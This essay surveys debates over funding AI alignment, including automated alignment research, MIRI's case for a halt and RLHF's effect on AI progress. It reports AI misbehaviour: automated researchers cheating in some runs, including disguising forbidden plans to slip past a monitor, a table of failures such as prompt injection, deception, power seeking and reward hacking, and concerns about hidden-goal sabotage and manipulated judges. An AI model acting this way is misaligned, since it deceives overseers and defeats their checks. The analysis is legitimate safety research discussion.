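Some go further and doubt that such work does any good. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, summarised the dispute. Critics say that today's methods are unlikely to work on superintelligent systems, and that companies need some alignment before they can release a product, so the research mostly helps them move faster. Defenders reply that researchers are learning useful lessons and that the methods should at least make the next generation or two of AI safe enough to help with alignment research. It is rare for scientists to disagree about whether a large part of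 their field is making things worse, rather than just about which projects deserve more money.

Without a paradigm, reviewers have no agreed standard for judging funding applications, so they rely on their personal views. This hurts unusual work most, because others may take years to recognize that it was good. But a paradigm could just as well emerge from experiments, so the lack of one doesn't show that funders should pay people to look for it. Some parts of the field, such as interpretability, also already have shared methods, although researchers in those areas and the rest of the field don't agree on how much the results matter.

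### The streetlight argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers work on questions they can make progress on instead of the ones that need answers. He compared them to the man in an old joke who drops his keys somewhere dark but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

This can happen even when researchers are diligent and honest. A researcher reaches a part of the problem that is hard even to think about clearly, makes no progress for months, and moves to a question where experiments give results. Wentworth thinks this move is especially harmful in alignment because the most dangerous failures are those that give poor feedback. If people can see a failure coming, they will probably fix it without much research. Researchers who choose questions for their quick feedback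 will therefore tend to neglect the failures that could do the most damage.

Imitation can reinforce the drift. Researchers copy colleagues who have money, confidence and a growing group of allies, and *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that people in interpretability have more of all three than those doing slow philosophy and mathematics. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar complaint about universities in *Academia's Abstraction Failure*. He argues that academics crowd into topics where they can show off prestigious methods, and that few can justify choosing their topic over anything but closely related ones. He claims that only about 2% could explain why their research is nearly the most cost-effective available, but this figure comes from a Twitter poll open to anyone, so it is very weak evidence.

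Wentworth's essay doesn't try to prove that most of the field works this way. He expected most researchers to have a story about why their own work was an exception, and thought answering them all would take hundreds of pages, so he linked to arguments elsewhere. The claim is hard to test because sensible researchers also start with questions they can answer, as long as the answers help with harder ones later. Wentworth accepts that interpretability can lay useful foundations this way. Open Philanthropy's preference for experiments on current models fits his argument, but it also fits the belief that those experiments are the best place to start. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to trace how the easy questions lead to the hard ones, and few people have a job that allows it.

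### Money from funders who don't understand the field

Researchers can only keep drifting towards easy questions if somebody pays them to. Wentworth described how this might happen in a 2023 discussion under the post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. Based on casual conversations with grantmakers, the post reported that they had recently gone from having too few promising projects to having too little money. When a reader asked why so few people were seeking public funding, Wentworth answered that he would rather have no funding at all.

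Asked to imagine spending $100 billion a year on alignment, he predicted that projects about alignment in name only would soon make up more than 90% of the field. He thinks average researchers, more than the best ones, determine which ideas spread. Once most of them were doing useless work, they would set standards that made such work look successful, and later grants would follow those standards. Useful projects might still exist, but newcomers and funders would struggle to find them. He argued that cancer research has survived a good deal of waste because clinical trials eventually show what works, and that alignment has no equivalent.

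Others in the discussion disagreed. One pointed out that the danger came from the amount of money and the difficulty of the subject, whoever was paying, and that alignment was still smaller than linguistics, a relatively small field. The same critic thought that private grantmakers also relied mostly on superficial signs of quality, and that universities had long supported specialised work that politicians didn't understand. The critic cited France, which has many secure, publicly funded research posts and had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the far larger United States. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians can check a proof, but a correct proof in an alignment paper may, as another participant noted, be about something that has no bearing on real AI systems.

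Machine learning is a harder case for Wentworth to explain, since the field is huge, receives a lot of public money and has made rapid progress. He replied that the parts of alignment with good feedback might do well too, but that these were not the dangerous parts. He also conceded that, leaving aside the risk of speeding up AI itself, he wasn't sure a large amount of badly directed funding would do net harm. He was confident only that it would do less than a tenth of the good expected if today's results grew in proportion to the budget. His argument gives funders who can't judge the work a reason to expect sharply diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that they should withhold funding.

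Judging the work takes time, and grantmakers had little of it in 2023. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder with part-time grantmakers, made 135 averaging about $38,000. One commenter who compared the two suspected that a well-known organisation could get $1 million more easily than an individual could get $10,000, because both grants took similar effort to assess and the organisation already had a reputation. If so, funding goes to people grantmakers already know, which helps only if those people are working on the right things.

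### Objections from researchers

Wentworth made one of the sharpest objections to prioritisation research, though he might seem a natural supporter of it. He sees "going meta" as one of the most common ways to escape the hard parts of a problem. He argued that thinking about what to work on feels easier than doing the work only because it is further from the concrete difficulties that would show a vague idea to be wrong. Someone who can't concentrate on the problem itself is unlikely to say anything useful about how to divide it.

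When pressed, Wentworth accepted a narrower version of the idea. He would pay people who already understand the hard parts to write about them, but he wouldn't hire recent graduates of a training programme to do it. The supporter of prioritisation research largely agreed, and added that Wentworth's influential writing was the kind of work he wanted to fund. But funders can't select people who understand the hard parts without some idea of what those parts are. Open competitions with several reviewers from opposing camps would help, though the reviewers might well choose different winners.

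A member of an alignment research team objected on more practical grounds that his team is constantly trying to work out what would solve alignment, and that the clearest signal comes from trying an idea and seeing where it fails. This is a strong argument against replacing experiments with planning, but supporters of prioritisation research propose only adding a little planning to the experiments. Experiments also answer some questions better than others. They can show that a method doesn't work, but a successful experiment doesn't show that the method was needed, or that it will still work on a system that knows more than its testers.

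Another researcher saw no need for a separate effort to work out what the problem is, because good scientists already spend much of their time looking for better questions. Supporters of such an effort reply that the Normandy landings and the Apollo programme would have failed, or taken far longer, without people working full time on the overall plan. But those planners knew what success would look like, which alignment researchers often don't. A better argument for a separate effort is that scientists choose questions within their own area, so nobody in interpretability has much reason to ask whether the field has twice as many people as it needs.

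One sceptic replied that, even if it does, redividing such a small field would achieve less than recruiting some of the many brilliant people who work on other things. In the example with sub-problems A and B, doubling the budget helped more than dividing it evenly. But the even division needed no extra money, and new recruits also have to decide what to work on.

The same sceptic's deeper worry was that prioritisation research may only restate what its author already believed. Interpretability researchers think interpretability will save us, and people who study the characters that models adopt think the same of their own subject. Somebody hired to decide between them would have to rely on the same kind of subjective judgement, because no experiment can show in advance who is right. A report that ranked research areas could therefore make one person's opinion seem better supported than it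 is. If funders then moved money because of the report, they would also lose some of the variety that protects them when everyone is wrong. Supporters instead expect careful comparison to turn up promising ideas on the fringes, but they have little evidence for this so far.

Some evidence suggests that careful argument can change minds. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) began with opposing views on where money and effort should go. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until neither wanted further changes. By the end, each had persuaded the other on many points and their positions were much closer. This was one exchange between two willing people, and an earlier debate between them, run the same way, hadn't brought them together like this. Two people can also agree and both be wrong. Still, the exchange suggests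 that such research can do more than restate the views its authors started with.

### An attempt to map the open problems

Some people who expect AI systems to do much of the research still want a better division of the problem. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, thinks the important task for today's theorists is to break alignment into concrete mathematical questions that stronger AI systems could work on. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) already provides a simple inventory. It takes a list of core problems and counts the research programmes that could address each one, with 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and six for the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction or shutdown. The list comes from one particular view of the field, and the counts don't show whether 24 is too many or six too few. They also don't show which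 problems depend on others, which a funder needs to know to choose between concentrating money and spreading it.

The dispute over who was doing alignment research led Gunnar Zarncke to write *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (2026). He first collected existing research programmes and matched the evidence from each to a list of eleven open problems. He then tried to restate every problem as a claim that could be true or false, and drew a graph of which claims depend on which. Two problems contained separate claims, so he split them, bringing the total to thirteen.

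Zarncke made protecting the people or processes that check an AI system a separate problem from making the system accept correction. Debate between AI systems shows why this separation is needed. In a simplified version of the game, the right side wins if both sides play perfectly and the judge is correct. If the judge is wrong about the point that decides the argument, a false claim can win. Researchers could therefore perfect the rules of debate and still get false answers if an AI system had manipulated the judge. Success requires both good rules and a protected judge, so a grant for debate is worth much less if nobody is working on the judge.

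Zarncke used AI tools to express parts of the map in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But most links between the claims are assumptions he entered by hand. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that they are true. A commenter who read the code complained that the debate result was trivial and that another theorem was just a statement about whole numbers with debate-related names. Zarncke accepted most of this but maintained that even a trivial example disproves the claim that debate always finds the truth.

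He was also cautious about what funders should conclude from gaps in the map. He found little evidence of work on some problems, including whether an AI system can trust a successor that it cannot fully verify. Such a gap might mean that researchers have neglected the problem, that it no longer matters, that they study it under another name, or that he made a mistake. Researchers also need not follow the order of the graph, because they can make progress on a later problem before anyone has solved an earlier one.

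The first version of the graph appeared to show a separate route to alignment through coherent extrapolated volition, the old idea that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The route looked valuable because it would bypass five other problems and hardly anyone was working on it. After readers sent public criticism, Zarncke published a revision on 22 August 2026 in which he no longer treated the idea as a separate route. This correction cost almost nothing. A funder who had acted on the first version would already have been paying people to follow a route that Zarncke no longer believed in.

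## The case for research done by AI systems

Funding a broad range of approaches and understanding the problem better both require skilled researchers, who are scarce and slow to train. Some researchers and funders therefore want AI systems to do much of the work. A funder can buy more of a model's time within days, without recruiting or mentoring anyone. If the research is cheap enough, the funder may not need to know the structure of the problem in advance, because the systems can try many approaches at once. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build an automated alignment researcher, but until recently no model was good enough to make this a practical use of grant money.

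*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a personal post by a researcher at Apollo Research, which develops ways to monitor AI systems, describes how a funder could proceed in stages. A team might start with $5 million. If it can show that an agreed measure of safety improves as spending rises, it gets $14 million, and if the improvement continues, $108 million. Over the three stages, spending on computing grows from $3 million to $100 million, while spending on staff and overheads grows from $2 million to $8 million. The AI systems could learn to raise the measure without making anything safer. The researcher accepts this risk and would stop the programme if it happened, but the funder would have to detect the problem first.

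### What has to go right

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argued for using the most advanced AI systems to strengthen safety, not just to advance AI. His main worry is that if AI systems do most of the work of making AI more powerful while a few slower human researchers do the work of making it safe, safety research will fall behind.

In a second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he proposed aiming first for an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is easier than aligning a superintelligent system. Anyone who could align a superintelligent system could also align this weaker one, and people who couldn't do the harder task alone might manage it with the weaker system's help.

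The plan requires AI systems to become good enough at research. Carlsmith expects this to happen, because a system able to escape human control would probably also be able to do excellent alignment research. But systems may become good enough at this research only shortly before they become able to escape.

The systems also have to be trustworthy enough to use. A system with hidden goals could sabotage its research or hold back its best work. Even a system without hidden goals is of little use unless people can check its results, because it may tell reviewers what they want to hear, exploit a loophole in a test, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

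Finally, even a trustworthy automated researcher needs computing power, staff and enough time to finish the work before companies build much stronger systems. Carlsmith admits that he has no clever answer to this problem and thinks slowing AI development remains extremely important. If the plan falls short, automated research could still help show that alignment is too hard, as in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario.

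### Ten failures with a score

AI systems can already do some alignment research well when someone has defined the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in smaller models. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

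| Failure | What the model does wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it knows to be false |
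| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four copies of Claude surveyed the existing research and five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the smaller model for about half an hour on one chip. It then submitted the trained model for scoring, read what the other four had found, and tried again. Monitoring programs rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

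The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method had covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved results on every test. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

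For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the automated researchers had only one test to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Automated research on a failure is therefore worth funding only after somebody has built several good tests of it.

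Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The participants had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five copies working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a human researcher's time would cost $1,200.

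This comparison favours the automated researchers. The humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the best automated method was selected from roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, which made those comparisons easy to win. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might do better. A fairer test compared 30 new automated runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance on where to start seems to add little once the tests exist.

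Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually the system had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, but in some cases it had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. The researchers did not report any method from these attempts as a success. But another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and it might miss tricks that a similar model would use. The researchers also note that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

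In a smaller experiment, an AI system worked on a stronger one, which is closer to what the plan eventually requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the result does not show that the two models were almost equally safe.

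### Questions without a score

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about how a model that works with tables could detect that it was getting a different kind of data. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model time and a supply of chips for each question. The original paper's authors then graded Claude's paper as conference reviewers would.

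They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Claude had done all the engineering, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments, and its initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But it abandoned its most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the project on characters, it planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but Claude mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research.

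Both projects ended with more than half of the budget for model time unspent, although the instructions encouraged Claude to use it. This counts against the claim that money turns directly into research. A larger grant would not have helped, because Claude lacked judgement about what to do next.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found nearly all the same weaknesses, so they are probably not specific to one company's model or software. The team plans further trials with newer models, which may well do better.

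### Why a defined failure is easier to hand over

Because both experiments used the same model, most of the difference in results probably comes from the task. In one experiment Claude received a new score after each short training run, while in the other it had to choose the question's scope and the evidence, and decide when to give up. Carlsmith predicted this pattern in 2025. He divided research by how people judge it, and the table adds an example of each kind.

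| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number go up" | They check whether an agreed measure improved | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Normal science | They compare ideas with experiments or check the mathematics | Finding out when a model fakes good behaviour |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety plan has overlooked a danger |

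Carlsmith wants to automate the first two kinds and use the results to make the third easier to check. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it also behaves well on harder ones that they can still check. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. This does not work if the model behaves well only when people can check its work, so researchers would also need ways to detect hidden goals.

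An honest AI system could still mislead the people who rely on its research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how automated research might produce a convincing safety assessment that contains serious errors nobody notices. People may then release a misaligned system because they believe it is safe, whereas if the research had found no solution, they would know they didn't have one. Buying more research could then do harm, because a large body of work that reaches the same conclusion would make people more confident in it.

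Cheap AI labour also helps companies make AI more powerful. A reader argued in a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this may always be easier to automate than alignment research, because companies can judge the results by revenue and try again after a failure. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful, because companies also want AI systems to do other work that is hard to judge, such as biology or business strategy, which gives them commercial reasons to get better at checking it. But they may not manage this until very powerful systems already exist.

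Whether automated research is worth funding therefore depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If the iteration view is right, people will notice most failures, write tests for them and let AI systems search for fixes. If the missing-theory view is right, the most important problems don't have tests yet, and conceptual research might supply them. The Apollo researcher calls automating that research the "holy grail" for large grants but finds today's models surprisingly poor at it. He also warns that a model that learned to do this work well could probably use the same skill to make AI more powerful.

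### Resolution's bet on theory

The largest attempt to overcome this difficulty is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 as Sequent. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Two of the founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also helped write the warning about undetected errors.

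Of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It will also pay for model time and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs, and it has set aside a small part of the money for grants to others.

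Resolution expects theory to make automated research easier to filter. AI systems can produce far more ideas than people can examine, so people need quick ways to discard the bad ones. An experiment can show that an idea fails in practice, and an attempted proof can show that its logic doesn't hold. In a made-up example, AI systems produce 1,000 results, of which only 20 are sound. A filter that keeps all the sound results and removes 90% of the others leaves 118, of which 17% are sound. Adding an equally good filter whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's leaves about 30, of which 67% are sound.

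Buying twice as many results would double both the number of sound results and the number of bad ones that get through, without improving either percentage. The second filter helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that people and AI systems both tend to miss. Resolution accepts that its proofs will describe only simplified systems, so it also plans to test the ideas in experiments.

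Resolution also needs people who can decide which theorems are worth proving, because it doesn't think current models do this as well as the best human researchers. It acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may hire some whom other new organisations need. The grant is built around AI labour, which will let a few good researchers do more, but at least for now Resolution still has to find them. Part of the $52 million is explicitly for hiring.

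Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time. If they can't find a way to align superintelligent systems, they want to find out why it is so hard and publish the obstacles. They stayed outside the AI companies partly because, in their words, "We might need to yell". The grant could therefore be useful even if they don't solve alignment, provided that they find a real obstacle. A few years without success would be much weaker evidence that alignment is hard, since the researchers might have chosen the wrong ideas.

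### Spending now or later

If AI labour gets better and cheaper, a donor might achieve more by waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a general argument for delaying some kinds of work. Research on a distant danger may address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. Other people might have done the same research anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

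He thought early effort should go instead into choosing a better direction, improving skills and organisations, and attracting more people. An hour spent on these might be worth ten times as much early on, because its benefits have longer to accumulate. He made an exception for research that must be done in a long sequence of steps, since extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Early research can also be worth doing if it shows whether a danger is real or helps the field grow.

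Ord assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on surveys in which experts' median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. About half of the shorter period has now passed, and many experts expect powerful AI much sooner than those dates. His argument therefore gives much less reason to delay alignment research than it did in 2014. But the point about later tools is now stronger, because the next generation of models may do in a day what a researcher now does in a month.

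*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* compares spending money on research now with investing it to spend later. Spending now is more likely to produce enough research if powerful AI arrives soon, while investing can pay for more research if it arrives later. In a simplified version of this choice, let *g* be the amount of useful research a saved dollar will buy next year divided by the amount it would buy today, counting both investment returns and cheaper AI labour. Let *p* be the chance that next year will be too late. Waiting a year is better if *g* × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1. If *p* is 30%, waiting is better if the saved dollar will buy twice as much research (2 × 0.7 = 1.4), but not if it will buy only 20% more (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84).

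This calculation assumes that a donor can buy any research at any time. But a donor who saves everything may later find that nobody has built the tests or learned how to check automated work. The best models may not be for sale, either. Resolution predicts that companies will withhold some of them from general use for long periods and share them only with organisations that have good security. It therefore makes sense for a donor to pay for preparation now, even if they save some money for AI labour later.

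Another reason to give early is that much larger donors may soon arrive. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one participant put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion at current valuations, though much of that money is still tied up in shares. Large funders find it easier to expand an existing organisation than to start one, so a small donor who helps found a good organisation today could influence where much larger sums go later. The argument is weaker if the new donors prefer other causes, because alignment researchers would then still need the money that today's donors had saved.

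The new money might also shrink before anyone can spend it. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost grants that its foundation had promised and faced demands to return money they had received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported the view that a crash in AI shares would not lead to such demands, since Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately. But a charity that has hired people because it expects a donation next year could still lose that donation.

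Some donors have a good reason to keep AI shares despite this risk. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise just when safety research is most urgent, and if progress stalls, the donors will have less money but also more time. But a company's shares can also fall because a rival has overtaken it or because investors had paid too much for them, which would leave less money for safety research without making AI any less dangerous.

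*Most donors get risk wrong* advises large donors to take more risk with their grants and less with their wealth. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, and buyers wanted more than they could get, so at least some of the staff seem to have kept theirs by choice. Donors can protect the groups they support without selling everything. Someone who has promised an organisation three years of funding could sell enough shares to cover the promise and keep the rest. A crash would then reduce the donor's future giving, but the organisation could finish the work it had started.

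## Two cases that the money is aimed at the wrong thing

A donor who keeps AI shares to pay for research later still assumes alignment research is worth funding. Two groups of critics reject this for opposite reasons. Some think alignment is so hard that no amount of money would solve it in the time left, so donors should fund efforts to halt AI development instead. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to manage its dangers as it did those of earlier technologies, and they think most of the useful work lies outside the models.

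### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on alignment since about 2003, longer than almost anyone else. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that influencing governments and the public would probably take priority over research. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI projects for a very long time.

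Both changes happened because GPT-4 and its predecessor were better than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and because policymakers and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Even so, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan he knew of looked worse.

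MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning behind the switch. In outline:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and systems far more capable than people may follow soon afterwards.
2. Those systems will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it.
3. Developers cannot reliably give them the intended goals with anything like today's methods.
4. A system with the wrong goals would take resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it.
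5. Researchers cannot solve this in the time left, even with a great deal of money.
6. Governments must therefore stop development until researchers can.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene soon. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make much the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes their view as being that policies short of a global halt are "basically irrelevant".

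The conclusion about funding depends on the claim that money cannot buy a solution in time. Someone who accepts the first four steps but thinks research might succeed has an excellent reason to spend more on it. MIRI gives two main reasons for thinking it won't succeed. The first is that good behaviour in tests, where an AI system has no real chance of seizing power, would not show how it would behave when it did have one, and a wrong theory might kill everyone the first time somebody relied on it. The second is that hardly anyone can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and whoever ran a crash programme would have to pick out those few experts from many people with strong incentives to oversell their favourite ideas. MIRI thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers.

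These are judgements, based largely on the field's record, including MIRI's own research, which it thinks mostly failed. Money might also reduce the shortage of good judges, though perhaps not quickly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, argue from the weaker premise that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That is a good argument for a halt if one is possible. It doesn't show that research is futile, since a programme that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would be worth an enormous amount.

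### What a halt would take

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition of states led by the United States and China. It limits the number of calculations, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that developers may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments approve and monitor it |
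| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit, so developers would not be allowed to train even a new model of that size. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict algorithm research, because better algorithms let developers build stronger systems with the same number of chips.

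A halt would do little unless it covered nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed. A slowdown looks more plausible than it did when Scher and colleagues wrote, but an endorsement from chief executives falls far short of an enforced treaty.

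Donors can't buy a treaty, but they can pay for preparation, such as developing ways to find chips and check what the chips are used for. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical systems they would need to shut down dangerous projects if they later decide to. This work has been cheap so far. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, about 2% of what Coefficient committed that year to technical safety, security and field-building.

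Larger sums might be hard to use well. *The Flood*, an essay on the new AI money and American politics, describes a handful of advocacy groups in Washington that mostly follow the same strategy. Prominent safety groups rejected a draft federal bill that would have made the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI national law, because it would also have overridden many other state laws. *The Flood* favors the draft and admits to some bias. But politicians who saw the groups attack the bill may now be afraid to propose compromises of their own. When most groups follow the same strategy, policy grants can fail together, just as research grants can.

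Campaigns for a halt can also put off people who would have funded other AI safety work. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill described trying to persuade a potential funder to support AI safety. The funder took this to mean stopping AI, which they thought would never happen, and was annoyed to hear such a "dumb idea". MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was partly to blame. This is one anecdote, but similar reactions among the new AI donors could cost the field a lot of funding.

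### What would count against it

The best reply to MIRI is that it has not shown research to be futile, and that its argument leaves little room for evidence against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads a reader to expect. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint has some merit, because if good behaviour by weaker systems is no evidence about stronger ones, no experiment on current models can reassure anyone.

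The claim that too few people can recognise a good solution is easier to test. Funders could give researchers from opposing camps the same set of alignment proposals, some containing serious flaws that their inventors had found but not published. If the researchers reliably caught the flaws and agreed on the reasons, a crash programme would look much more feasible. The evidence would be even stronger if they could predict which methods would stop working, and when, over several generations of models. If they did no better than chance, MIRI would have a good case against large research budgets.

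The proposal for a halt could be wrong even if MIRI is right about alignment. If developers learned to train dangerous systems on a few chips that inspectors couldn't find, no treaty based on counting chips would work. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their plan, which is one reason they want governments to act soon.

### Does alignment research speed up AI?

Some critics go further and say that alignment research does harm, because it makes AI more useful and so attracts more investment. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. With RLHF, developers ask people to compare or rate the model's answers, so nobody has to write down exactly what makes an answer good. They then train a second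 model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model until the second one scores its answers highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and Geoffrey Irving started the larger team that applied it to language models. Christiano expected RLHF to fail where people couldn't judge the consequences of a system's actions, but he thought researchers needed a working version before they could study those failures or build better methods, such as debate. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, released in late 2022. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

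That same month, Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue. He thought training a model to imitate well-written answers worked nearly as well. He also thought people were excited by ChatGPT mainly because it was free, easy to talk to and much better than they had expected, and that they would have discovered how good the models were within months anyway. Delaying RLHF, he argued, would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and progress might then have been more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

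A critic in the comments guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and gave RLHF most of the credit. RLHF let developers control a chatbot much more finely, including stopping it from saying the kind of offensive things that had ruined earlier chatbots. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that it seemed commercially useless. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was another commenter's guess.

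Christiano and the critic were closer than they first seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably willing to accept.

| What sped up AI | Christiano's guess at the time lost |
| --- | --- |
| His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| A lasting 2–5% rise in AI investment | One to two weeks |
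| The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |

The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up the arrival of powerful AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment would, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Nobody has good data on any of this. But even if ChatGPT sped up the arrival of powerful AI by ten times as much as Christiano estimated, that would be less than a year.

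Companies would probably have developed RLHF anyway, because they badly wanted models that did what customers asked. Christiano thought this outcome became more certain as the models improved. Another commenter replied that in that case his work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently can matter a great deal. He is right, but developing a technique sooner means companies profit from it sooner, as well as learning its safety lessons sooner.

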